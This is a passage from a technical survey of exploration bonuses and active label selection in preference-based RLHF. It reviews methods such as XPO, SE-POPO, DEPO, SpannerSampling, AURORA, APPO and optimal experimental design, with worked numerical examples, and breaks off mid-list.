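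The test of the full method is less convincing. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons with the initial model, XPO 73.0% and DPO 72.4%. To save computation, SE-POPO's implementation drops the part of the bonus that requires fresh samples. The remaining part lowers the probability of the comparison policy's responses, much as XPO's term does. Chen and colleagues prove that the simplified bonus has nearly the same guarantee when β is very small.

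### A bonus that can cancel out

Li and colleagues argue that the usual theoretical bonus does not encourage exploration at all. Their argument uses J*(r) without the calibration step. Under the KL penalty, J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x), which the learner can raise by adding a constant to every reward. The bonus then does not favor any policy over another, and Li and colleagues prove that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

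They find a worse problem with other penalties of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)]. Let u be the ratio π/π_ref. The reward function that makes π the best policy is βf′(u), plus a constant that labels cannot reveal. Setting this constant to zero and substituting the reward into J gives

J*(r) = β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)]

For three common penalties, and leaving out constants, this becomes:

| Penalty | f(u) | Bonus | Effect on the policy |
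|---|---|---|---|
| KL | u log u | E_ref[u], which is always 1 | None |
| Forward KL | −log u | E_ref[log u] | Pulls it toward the reference model |
| Hellinger distance | (1 − √u)² | E_ref[√u] | Pulls it toward the reference model |

In the two-answer example, the Hellinger bonus is 1 for the reference model and 0.51 for a policy that gives B 77% of the time, so the learner would get a larger bonus by leaving B unexplored.

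But the failure occurs only when the calibration step is left out. If the average reward of the reference model's responses is zero, the reference model's value is also zero, because it incurs no penalty. J*(r) is the highest value of any policy, so it can't be negative, and it equals zero only when the reference model is optimal. The calibrated bonus is therefore smallest at the reference model, whatever the penalty, and it pushes the policy away from it.

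VPO includes this step, and XPO's derivation fixes the average reward in the same way. Li and colleagues accept that the terms XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice encourage exploration. They found the flaw in a simplified definition of the bonus, and a developer who applied that definition to a new penalty could reproduce the flaw.

Their proposed repair, the general exploratory bonus, starts from a condition on how the bonus changes. The less often the learner has sampled a response, the more strongly the bonus should push up its probability. Past sampling is hard to measure, so they use the reference model's probabilities in its place. Formally, the condition is

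∂²(bonus) / ∂π(y|x) ∂π_ref(y|x) < 0

The repair keeps the formula E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)] but replaces the ratio u with a function that decreases as π(y|x) rises. For the KL penalty, the formula reduces to E_ref[u], so one choice is E_ref[−π(y|x)]. This term pushes down the probability of each response in proportion to its probability under the reference model, which leaves more probability for rare responses. Another choice is E_ref[1/π(y|x)], and u = 1 − log π(y|x) gives XPO's term again.

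The theorem behind the repair shows only that these bonuses meet the derivative condition, and does not bound regret or the number of labels. The condition also treats rarity under the reference model as uncertainty. A response that the reference model rarely gives therefore keeps its bonus even after a thousand labels have shown that it is bad, and only the DPO loss can then counteract the bonus.

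Li and colleagues compared the bonuses over three rounds of training with the KL penalty. The table gives win rates against the initial model, with a reward model as the judge:

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Bonus without calibration | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Best of three corrected bonuses | 81.0% | 75.0% |

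The second row matches the first exactly, as it should if the bonus is constant. Comparing the other rows gives weaker evidence. Each earlier method did worse than DPO on at least one model. The last row takes the best of three variants, and a different variant came first on each model. Training also applied the corrected bonus only to rejected responses, to keep preferred responses from losing probability, but the theorem does not include this restriction.

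The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the initial model rarely solved, where exploration should matter most. Li and colleagues kept about 12,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with DPO solved 23% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 28% to 29% for models trained with the corrected bonuses.

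### Uncertainty based on past comparisons

A bonus can measure uncertainty from the labels the learner already has, as the confidence-based algorithms for linear rewards do. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combine such a measure with SE-POPO's preference bonus in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, DEPO, uses the same kind of formula as those algorithms to calculate a pair's uncertainty b from the difference ψ between its responses' features. It adds b to the estimated reward difference before converting the sum into a win probability, so a pair gets a larger bonus if ψ points in a direction that past comparisons rarely covered.

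Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds on regret, measured in win probability. Besides a shared term that grows as √T, they contain

- in general: e^(O(S)) · d · √T
- with diverse comparisons: e^(O(S)) · √d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²)

Here S limits the length of the reward weights and therefore the largest reward difference. The second bound assumes that, in every round, the average of ψψᵀ is at least γ in every direction. Zhang and colleagues present it as a guarantee that adapts to the task and can improve on the worst case.

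The second bound can't improve on the first by more than the logarithmic factors that both leave out. The analysis assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so the average squared differences across d directions add up to at most 1, and γ is at most 1/d. At γ = 1/d, √(dT/γ) equals d√T, the same as in the first bound. Less even coverage makes γ smaller and the second bound larger. The √d/γ² term is also large. With the 512 features that DEPO uses in its experiments, it is at least 5.9 million, while the total regret over T rounds can never exceed T.

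Both bounds also contain e^(O(S)), so DEPO's guarantee brings back the exponential dependence on the reward range that SE-POPO removed.

In practice, DEPO takes the features from the hidden states of a frozen language model and rescales the uncertainty so that a typical pair has b of about 0.02 in every round. In the theory, b should shrink as labels accumulate, but here only its relative size changes. Adding 0.02 also has little effect on training. Because b does not depend on the policy, it only shifts the point on the logistic curve at which the learner computes its update, which changes the strength of the bonus's pull on a typical pair by at most about 2%.

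After three rounds, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons with the initial model on held-out prompts, and POPO, the procedure that SE-POPO runs in each stage, won 73.2%, each with a reported uncertainty of about 0.5 points. DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space somewhat more evenly than the other methods'. But because b is small, it is hard to attribute either result to the history-based part of the bonus. DEPO's implemented bonus also rises with the probability of the comparison policy's responses, whereas XPO's and SE-POPO's bonuses fall with it, and this difference could matter more.

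### What poor coverage costs

Even a bonus with a good label bound helps only if the learner can minimise the loss and generate the responses it needs to explore. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count feedback queries separately from generated responses. Their theorems use numerical rewards, but they state that their main algorithms extend to preference labels.

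They study policies that multiply the reference model's probabilities by exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), with d features. The learner discovers a response's features only by generating it. Let C be the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference model's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are:

| Method | Feedback requests | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can be as many as the smaller of C and e^(R_max/β) | About as many as the requests |
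| XPO | d²/ε² | No efficient method known |
| SpannerSampling, their algorithm | R_max² · d² / (β · min(ε, β)) | C · (R_max/β)² · (feedback requests)² |

Poor coverage therefore need not increase the number of labels, but it does increase the amount of generation. Foster and colleagues prove that some such increase is unavoidable. With rewards that differ by at most 1, there are problems where any algorithm must either get feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of order

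min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

In these problems, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can either search for a θ that makes this response common, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from the reference model until the response appears.

For realistic numbers of features, this lower bound is modest. With 4,096 features, it peaks at about 3,000 when β is 1/16 and is only about two when β is 0.02, ignoring an unspecified constant. The theorem shows that coverage matters in principle, but it doesn't prove that exploring with a 7-billion-parameter model must be resource-intensive.

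SpannerSampling saves labels by generating many responses and asking about few of them:

1. For each prompt, sample many pairs from the reference model. Ask for feedback only when a pair's feature difference points in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly.
2. Fit a reward model to all the feedback so far.
3. Draw one response from the reference model and another from a policy that favours high estimated rewards. Get feedback on both, and repeat from step 2.

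The policy in step 3 ignores the estimated reward difference if it is still too uncertain after the first step. To sample from this policy, the learner draws responses from the reference model and accepts each one with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. This works only if the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model is never much higher than the acceptance step allows. Ignoring uncertain estimates keeps this ratio within a constant factor of C for most pairs, even while the reward model is still wrong.

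In the harder version of the previous section's two-answer problem, with β = 0.05, the reference model gives the valuable answer B once in 3.3 million responses. Online DPO can fail for 1.6 million labelled rounds. SpannerSampling would also generate about 1.6 million pairs before B appeared, but it would save labels by not requesting them for pairs that compare A with itself, because their feature difference is zero. It would request a label when B appeared, because B's features would be unfamiliar.

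The guarantee requires many feedback requests and far more generated responses when the learner needs high accuracy. With ten features, R_max = 1, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C = 55, the formulas give 100,000 feedback requests and about 5 × 10^13 generated responses. The final policy still samples by accepting and rejecting responses from the reference model. With these numbers and 100,000 exploration rounds, the sampler as written would draw about 170,000 responses to deliver one answer.

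Foster and colleagues also prove that changing only the training loss cannot, in general, match SpannerSampling's guarantee. Their proof covers algorithms that request feedback only on responses sampled from policies of the form above. These include XPO, VPO and any other method that chooses such a policy by minimising a loss. No algorithm in this group can guarantee both a polynomial number of feedback requests and a polynomial running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with e^(1/β). The proof relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time.

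The proof encodes such a logic problem in the features. Each response represents a clause, and θ assigns true or false to every variable. Unless θ satisfies many clauses, its policy almost always produces the same useless response. Finding a policy worth sampling from is therefore as hard as solving the logic problem. SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty by selecting among responses after generating them. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so gradient descent may still find good exploratory policies for actual language models.

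Exploring token by token can greatly reduce the computation needed for generation. A probability ratio of 2 at each token can become 2^100 over a 100-token response, but the computation needed by a variant of SpannerSampling depends on the per-token ratio instead of the full-response ratio. This variant requires the best policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which does not follow from a linear reward. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse.

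Training experiments also show how much the starting model matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a program rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, but Clay and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the starting probability within one model. It failed to learn the task when they had first trained it to avoid the quotation, and learned quickly when they had first trained it to produce the quotation.

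## How many labels can be saved by asking only when unsure?

A deployed assistant gets its prompts from users and can't choose them. It has to answer every prompt but, like SpannerSampling, can decline to ask for a label. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) sets two goals for such a learner: regret should grow more slowly than the number of prompts T, and the number of labels should grow only like log T. The label theorems come close to these goals when the best response to every prompt beats all others by a gap of at least Δ.

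### The rule

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, proposed an algorithm called AURORA. Each prompt has A possible responses. The learner knows a class of preference functions that contains the true one, and none of these functions allows circular preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each function is a difference in rewards. For each new prompt, the learner follows these steps:

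1. Keep every function that agrees closely enough with the learner's own predictions on the pairs labelled so far. The squared differences may add up to at most a tolerance M.
2. Find the best response to the new prompt under each remaining function.
3. If all the functions pick the same response, give it and don't ask.
4. If they disagree, draw two responses from their various picks, show both and ask for a label.

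Step 4 draws responses uniformly at first. Once the regret so far might have reached about √(AT/M), it favours those with high estimated rewards.

With high probability, the learner never discards the true function. So if all the remaining functions rank the same response highest, that response is the best one, and the learner loses nothing by not asking for a label.

### Why a gap limits the number of labels

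When the learner asks for a label, at least one remaining function ranks a wrong response at least as high as the best one. The true function puts the best response ahead by at least Δ, so the two functions differ by at least Δ on this pair, even though both fit the earlier labels. If the eluder dimension is d, the learner can compare such pairs at most about 4Md/Δ² times. But step 4 may draw a different pair, and allowing for this multiplies the limit by up to A².

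The full theorem also covers the second way of drawing responses. Up to logarithms, it guarantees

regret: min( √(ATM), A²M²d/Δ )

labels: min( T, A³M³d²/Δ² )

Without A and M, these become min(√T, d/Δ) and min(T, d²/Δ²). For d = 10 and a million prompts, they give:

| Gap Δ | Labels | Share of prompts labelled | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.04% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
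| 0.03 | 110,000 | 11% | 330 |
| 0.01 or less | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Again ignoring constants, the 10,000 labels in the second row are at least as many as the batch algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs for a final error of 0.1. The learner saves labels by no longer asking once it can tell the best response from every other. The remaining 990,000 labels would refine its estimates without changing its answers.

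The omitted factors are large. With five possible responses, A³ is 125, so the second row's count rises to 1.25 million and the bound allows a label on every prompt. For rewards linear in d features, M is of order d log T, which turns d² into d⁵. The most favourable case has two responses per prompt. With reward differences of at most 1, 95% confidence and all the constants from the proof, the theorem then guarantees a saving at Δ = 0.1 only after about 5 × 10^20 prompts.

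### What no algorithm can avoid

Sekhari and colleagues derived their lower bound from ordinary bandits, in which each action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with some unknown probability. Any learner that works from comparisons can also play a bandit by taking its two chosen actions one after the other and counting the one with the higher reward as the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. If the actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities p and q, the first wins with probability (1 + p − q)/2. This is a valid preference model with the same gap, so the known limits for bandits also apply to learning from comparisons.

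Every algorithm therefore has regret of order √(AT) on some problem. An algorithm whose regret never exceeds this order also needs on the order of A/Δ² labels on some problem with Δ = √(A/T), where A/Δ² equals T. AURORA's bounds match these lower bounds in Δ and T, up to logarithms, but not in A.

A large gap doesn't always save many labels. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) studied learners that ask an expert for the best response rather than a preference label. They found a class of only √T functions for which any learner that asks fewer than √T times can have regret of at least √T, even with a large gap. This can happen when each function makes an exception for a different prompt, since labels on other prompts don't reveal the exception.

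### A threshold for linear rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* makes the label count independent of the number of responses by assuming rewards are linear in d known features. Its algorithm, APPO, draws a comparison response at random and finds the response with the highest optimistic advantage over it. It then calculates the pair's uncertainty u, which also appears in the bonus for linear dueling bandits. If u is at most a threshold Γ, APPO shows the pair without asking for a label and leaves its estimates and policy unchanged. Otherwise, it redraws the first response from its current policy, asks for a label and updates.

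The threshold Γ has to be low enough that skipping a label is safe. In a skipped round, the first response falls short of the best one by at most 2ρu, where the error radius ρ is of order κ√d. Setting Γ to about Δ/(κ√d) makes this shortfall smaller than Δ. Every wrong response falls short by at least Δ, so the first response must be one of the best.

Each label, on the other hand, comes from a pair with u above Γ. By the elliptical-potential argument, this can happen at most about d/Γ² times, which gives

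labels: κ²d²/Δ²

up to logarithms of quantities other than T. T drops out because APPO learns only from labelled rounds, so its error radius depends on the number of labels and not on the number of prompts. Regret is of order d²/Δ when κ is treated as a constant, and it depends on the number of responses only through a logarithm.

Ignoring constants, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1 again give 10,000 labels, but now for any number of prompts. But with the constants from the proof and reward differences of at most 1, Γ is about 7 × 10^−6. Even after a million labels, a pair whose features differ by a vector of length 1 still has an uncertainty of at least 0.001, which is far above Γ, so the learner would ask about every such pair.

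A developer would therefore have to tune Γ. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of threshold for numerical rewards and tested several values on a simulated problem with 16 features and a gap of about 0.18. Over 10,000 rounds, average regret was 405 for a learner that used every reward and 236 with Γ near Δ/√d. With the largest threshold it was 1,790, and that learner was still losing reward at the end. Setting the threshold in APPO requires Δ, and the paper suggests a grid search when Δ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a method that doesn't require Δ, but its regret in the same test was 748.

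The guarantee that labels don't grow with T holds with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, the learner may stop asking while it is still wrong and lose reward on every later prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that setting δ to 1/T limits expected regret but adds a factor of log T to the label count. Sekhari and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. If an algorithm's expected regret always grows more slowly than any power of T, its label count must eventually grow at least as fast as A log T/Δ² on some problems.

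APPO's test can also waste labels, because it depends only on how uncertain a reward difference is and not on whether the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show the effect for a fixed pool of d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a reward difference of ε and the others a difference of 1. Finding every winner takes about d/ε² labels if the learner always asks about the most uncertain difference, but only d + 1/ε² if it also uses the estimated differences. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 labels against 110.

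### When the saving disappears

The gap Δ is the smallest margin on any prompt. If the two best responses to a single prompt differ in reward by 0.001, d²/Δ² rises to 100 million for d = 10. APPO's definition of the gap excludes exact ties, but near-ties still weaken its bound, as they do the offline bound of Chen and Tan.

Sekhari and colleagues have a second bound that allows some close prompts. If T_ε prompts have a gap of at most ε, the number of labels is, without A and M, at most of order

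T_ε² + d²/ε²

for whichever ε makes this smallest. The square makes the bound fragile. With ε = 0.1, only 1,000 close prompts in a million are enough to raise it to a million. Lowering ε to 0.01 doesn't help, because d²/ε² is then a million by itself. When the expert names the best response directly, Sekhari and colleagues get T_ε instead of T_ε², so 1,000 close prompts add only 1,000 labels.

A wrong reward class causes a worse failure, because the learner can stop asking for labels too early. Suppose every function in the class makes reward proportional to the length of the answer, with an unknown positive or negative factor. In the first few thousand prompts, users ask for explanations and people prefer the longer answers, so only positive factors remain. Users then ask for one-line summaries. Every remaining function ranks the longer answer first, so the learner gives that answer without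 asking for a label. A learner that always asked for labels would at least collect some that contradict its model.

Zhang and colleagues showed that, with numerical rewards, their guarantee still holds if the best linear function is wrong by no more than about Δ/√d on any response. For a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 0.03 with ten features and 0.0016 with 4,096. If the error is well above this limit, then on some problems every algorithm loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds roughly equals the number of responses.

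A developer can guard against this by labelling a random sample of the skipped prompts. In the example with 10,000 labels, checking 1% of the other 990,000 prompts would nearly double the label count.

### A version of DPO that labels its own pairs

Neither algorithm is practical for a full language model. Listing the reward functions that fit the labels is impossible, and a response drawn uniformly from all strings, as APPO requires, would be gibberish. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* therefore turns the idea into a variant of DPO called ADPO:

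1. Take a batch of response pairs and calculate the reward difference that the current policy implies for each.
2. If the difference is smaller than a threshold, get the recorded preference label.
3. Otherwise, treat the response that the policy favours as the winner.
4. Take a DPO training step on all the pairs.

The paper prints the formula with the inequality reversed, but its reported label counts fit the version given here. The main experiment used a threshold of 1.5, so the model labelled a pair itself when it gave one response at least an 82% chance of being preferred.

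The paper acknowledges that APPO's theorem doesn't cover ADPO, and the two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Once APPO has learned that two responses are nearly equal, it stops requesting labels for them, while ADPO continues because the predicted difference is small. If a pair is unfamiliar but the model predicts a large difference, APPO requests a label and ADPO doesn't. ADPO then trains on its own prediction, which makes an error in it harder to correct.

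In 2024, the researchers tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, whole dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own labels, best version | 43,000 | 58.50 |
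| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* presents this as better performance with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the second half of the dataset helped little on these benchmarks. The fourth row also suggests that ADPO's advantage comes from training on its own labels rather than from choosing which pairs to ask about.

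ADPO's average advantage over DPO also depends on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where it scored 3.6 points higher. Without that benchmark, its average would be 0.3 points lower. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 20.4, below the 27.9 the model had scored before any preference training.

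### Asking during a task

In imitation learning, a learner tries to match an expert at a task with many steps. It can watch demonstrations, or it can act for itself and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Sekhari and colleagues proved that if the expert's choices are noisy, learning only from demonstrations can require a number of them that grows exponentially with the number of steps, while a learner that asks can avoid this growth.

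For example, suppose a task has 50 steps with two actions each, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the expert picks the right action 60% of the time. A demonstration follows the right path to the end about once in 120 billion attempts, so the later states on that path almost never appear in the data. A learner that can ask the expert questions can ask about the same state repeatedly until the majority answer is clear, then move on to the next. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 350 answers per step, or about 17,000 in total, are enough to get all 50 steps right with 95% confidence.

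Most of this gain comes from choosing where to ask. The rule for when not to ask then limits the number of queries. Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step, which multiplies the label bound by the number of steps. Their expert compares two actions by how well the task would go if the expert took over afterwards. The learner can therefore find better actions than the expert would choose, and so outperform the expert.

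## How much does it help to choose which answers are compared?

A learner that serves users has to take prompts as they come and can only decide whether to ask for a label. A developer with a pool of prompts and responses can send any pair in the pool to an annotator. Choosing the pairs well can save nearly all the labels or hardly any, depending largely on whether the items share known features and how noisy the labels are.

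### Ranking items with known features

The largest proved saving comes from ranking. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied n items with known positions in a d-dimensional space. A person ranks the items by their distance from an ideal point, which the learner doesn't know, and answers every comparison without error. This setting also covers rewards that are linear in d known features.

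Each comparison places the ideal point on one side of a plane. The planes for all pairs of items divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. There are about n^(2d)/(2^d · d!) cells, or about 3 × 10^26 for 1,000 items in five dimensions. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so the learner needs at least 88 comparisons to identify one cell. If every ordering of the 1,000 items were possible, it would need at least about 8,500.

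The algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the earlier ones, skipping any comparison whose result already follows from previous answers. After k items, the chance that previous answers don't settle a new comparison is about 2d/k² on average, up to a constant. The next item has k possible comparisons, so the algorithm needs to ask only about 2d/k of them. Summing over all items gives a total of order d log n comparisons.

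For 1,000 items and five dimensions, d log₂ n is about 50, which is below the minimum of 88, so the formula gives only the order of magnitude. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum.

A learner that picks pairs at random must ask about almost all of them. At least d planes border the cell that contains the ideal point, and if the learner never asks about the pair that defines one of these planes, it can't rule out the ranking on the other side. To have a 50% chance of including five particular pairs, it must ask about roughly 435,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

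Random choice does this badly only because the ranking has to be exact. Suppose the learner picks 100 of the 1,000 items at random and compares all 4,950 pairs among them. Jamieson and Nowak's results imply that any possible ranking consistent with those answers misorders, on average, a share of all pairs that scales as d/100², or about 0.05% ignoring a constant. A reward model can usually tolerate such errors. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) likewise finds that an approximate ranking can be practical when an exact one is not.

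Noise weakens the result further. If every label is wrong with probability at most p, the learner can repeat each comparison and take the majority, which raises the total to order d log²(n)/(1 − 2p)². But p must bound the error rate for every pair, including the one with the closest rewards. If the rewards of 1,000 items are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, neighbours differ by about 0.001 and 1/(1 − 2p)² is about four million. Any learner then needs a very large number of comparisons to find the exact ranking.

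Repeating a comparison also fails if a person or an AI judge makes the same mistake every time. Jamieson and Nowak instead compare both items with others that probably lie between them. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. The algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its two-dimensional ranking disagreed with 31% of the human judgements, compared with 23% for a two-dimensional model fitted to all the data.

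### What the Bradley-Terry model adds

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies items without known features. An item's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. The algorithm compares each item with random rivals until a confidence interval shows which group it belongs to, such as the top ten. Items that are easy to place drop out early, which leaves more comparisons for the hard ones. If there are n items and neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, the algorithm needs on the order of n² comparisons, while random collection needs on the order of n³. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is roughly a million comparisons instead of a billion for 1,000 items.

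Choosing which answers to compare therefore helps even without features. Heckel and colleagues proved that also assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor if all win probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

This is consistent with Jamieson and Nowak. The Bradley-Terry model alone gives each of the n items its own unknown strength, so comparing two items reveals little about the rest. With known features, the whole ranking depends on d unknown numbers, so one comparison can determine the results of many others. This only helps when the pool is large compared with d. If the pool has at most d + 1 items, every ordering is possible. For example, a reward model with 4,096 features could in principle produce any ordering of 4,000 responses.

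The level of noise matters too. If the better item almost always wins, ranking resembles sorting, and an algorithm built for the Bradley-Terry model can find the top item with about n log n comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is about 10,000 comparisons, while the general algorithm needs about ten million. But relying on the Bradley-Terry model can also make an algorithm fail when preferences don't fit it. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some Bradley-Terry win rates with random ones in simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for more regular preferences failed often, while theirs kept working.

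### The prompt that random sampling misses

In reward learning, the developer can choose prompts as well as responses. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. Their example has N prompts, two features, and a good and a bad response to each prompt. The true reward weight vector is α · (1/2, √3/2), and the learner knows that its length is at most α.

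| Prompts | Feature difference, good minus bad | True reward difference | Estimate without the odd prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N − 1 ordinary prompts | (1, 0) | α/2 | α |
| One odd prompt | (−1/2, √3/2) | α/2 | −α/2 |

Labels on ordinary prompts contain no information about the second feature. If they all favour the good response, maximum likelihood puts all the weight on the first feature and gets the odd prompt backwards. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes wrong labels very rare. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the learner fails this way with probability at least 98% and loses 9.2 on the odd prompt.

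However, they measure the error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, as in the objective J, the loss is only 0.0009. The result also holds only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. A random learner reaches the odd prompt after 10,000 labels on average, and one correct label there is enough to fix the ranking.

The odd prompt resembles the rare answer B in the two-answer example, but it is easier to find because it is already in the pool, where an algorithm can detect its unusual features before collecting any labels. Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, uses this by searching the whole pool in each round for the prompt and pair of answers with the most uncertain reward difference. It then gets a label for that pair and refits the reward model.

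APO's error on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. Its error bound contains √κ, while the bound for an earlier algorithm by Mehta and co-authors contains κ, so the number of labels needed for a given error grows with κ instead of κ². For reward differences of up to 5, κ is about 150, so this factor in the number of labels drops from about 23,000 to 150.

### Optimal design

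Statisticians call the choice of what to measure experimental design. Let z be the feature difference of a pair, and let λ_z be the share of labels that the learner spends on it. If all comparisons are close to even, the information per label is proportional to

M = Σ λ_z · z zᵀ

After n labels, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair z is proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z / n. Two criteria are common:

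- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the reward weights.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs in the pool.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same design achieves both, and that the largest value is then exactly d. It can't be smaller, because the average of zᵀM⁻¹z under the design is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, geometrically, the vectors with zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ d form the smallest ellipsoid that contains the whole pool.

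In the two-answer example, which has a single feature, the optimal design always compares A with B. The largest value is then 1, compared with 500 for pairs from the reference model.

Suppose the pool contains all pairs of responses, and the baseline is one response to each prompt. The theorem then implies that a fixed dataset collected under an optimal design has a squared coverage coefficient Λ² of at most d for every policy. The pessimistic bound of κ²dΛ²/ε² labels becomes κ²d²/ε², the same order as for online algorithms that explore. Judged by these upper bounds, choosing comparisons with a good design before collecting any labels does as well as adapting the choice to the labels.

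*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) computes an approximate design over an existing pool, sends the selected pairs to annotators, and fits the reward model once. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the approach to questions in which people rank several answers, but doesn't prove that the result is near-optimal.

These designs ignore the factor p(1 − p), which makes lopsided comparisons less informative. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that they may therefore not be optimal. Its own design includes an estimate of the factor and also chooses which annotator to ask. The correction matters little if rewards differ by at most 1, because p(1 − p) then lies between 0.197 and 0.25, and ignoring it can raise the largest variance by at most 27%. If rewards differ by up to 5, ignoring it can raise the largest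 variance by a factor of up to 38. Since p depends on the unknown rewards, a developer can correct for it only after seeing some labels.

### Spending labels on the close pairs

An optimal design also ignores whether the winner of a pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's variance by its squared reward difference. For a learner that has to name the winner of every pair in the pool, they measure the difficulty by

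ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

where θ is the vector of true reward weights and H is M with each term multiplied by p(1 − p).

In the previous section's example of ten unrelated pairs, one pair has a reward difference of 0.1 and the others have a difference of 1. Here ρ* is about 447, and the best design assigns 90% of the labels to the close pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,700 labels divided roughly this way are enough to identify the better answer in all ten pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 42,000 divided equally.

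Which pair is close isn't known in advance, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm narrows down the candidates in rounds. In each round it removes the pairs whose estimated reward difference is above a threshold, then halves the threshold. At the end it requests fresh labels for every comparison it made, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for comparisons chosen in response to earlier labels.

The leading term in the number of labels is ρ*, up to logarithms. Zhao and Jun also proved that any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on all such problems needs, on average, at least

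8 · κ_B · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward difference. In the ten-pair example, this is about 1,500. The leading term is therefore within a factor of 1/(8κ_B) of the best possible, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor is 19 if differences reach 5 and about 2,750 if they reach 10, so "near-optimal" is a fair description only for a moderate range of rewards.

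The remaining terms are a bigger problem. Before the first round, the algorithm needs a warm-up phase to get a rough estimate of the rewards. With the constants from the proof, the warm-up alone needs about 1.9 million labels in the ten-pair example, over 40 times as many as dividing the labels equally would need.

Zhao and Jun's second method needs no warm-up, though they don't prove a general bound for it. It always labels the pair with the largest value of

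(width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward difference|

Both parts are necessary. In a simulation with 100 pairs, selecting pairs only for their small estimated differences did much worse. The 40 hardest pairs all varied in one shared direction, so the labels went to that direction while the others stayed uncertain.

Identifying every winner is also a stricter goal than RLHF requires, since confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how errors in the reward model affect the final policy.

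### Planning before the labels arrive

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied experimental design to tasks with several steps. Their algorithm, REGIME, finishes gathering trajectories before anyone labels one:

1. Learn how actions change the state, without any labels.
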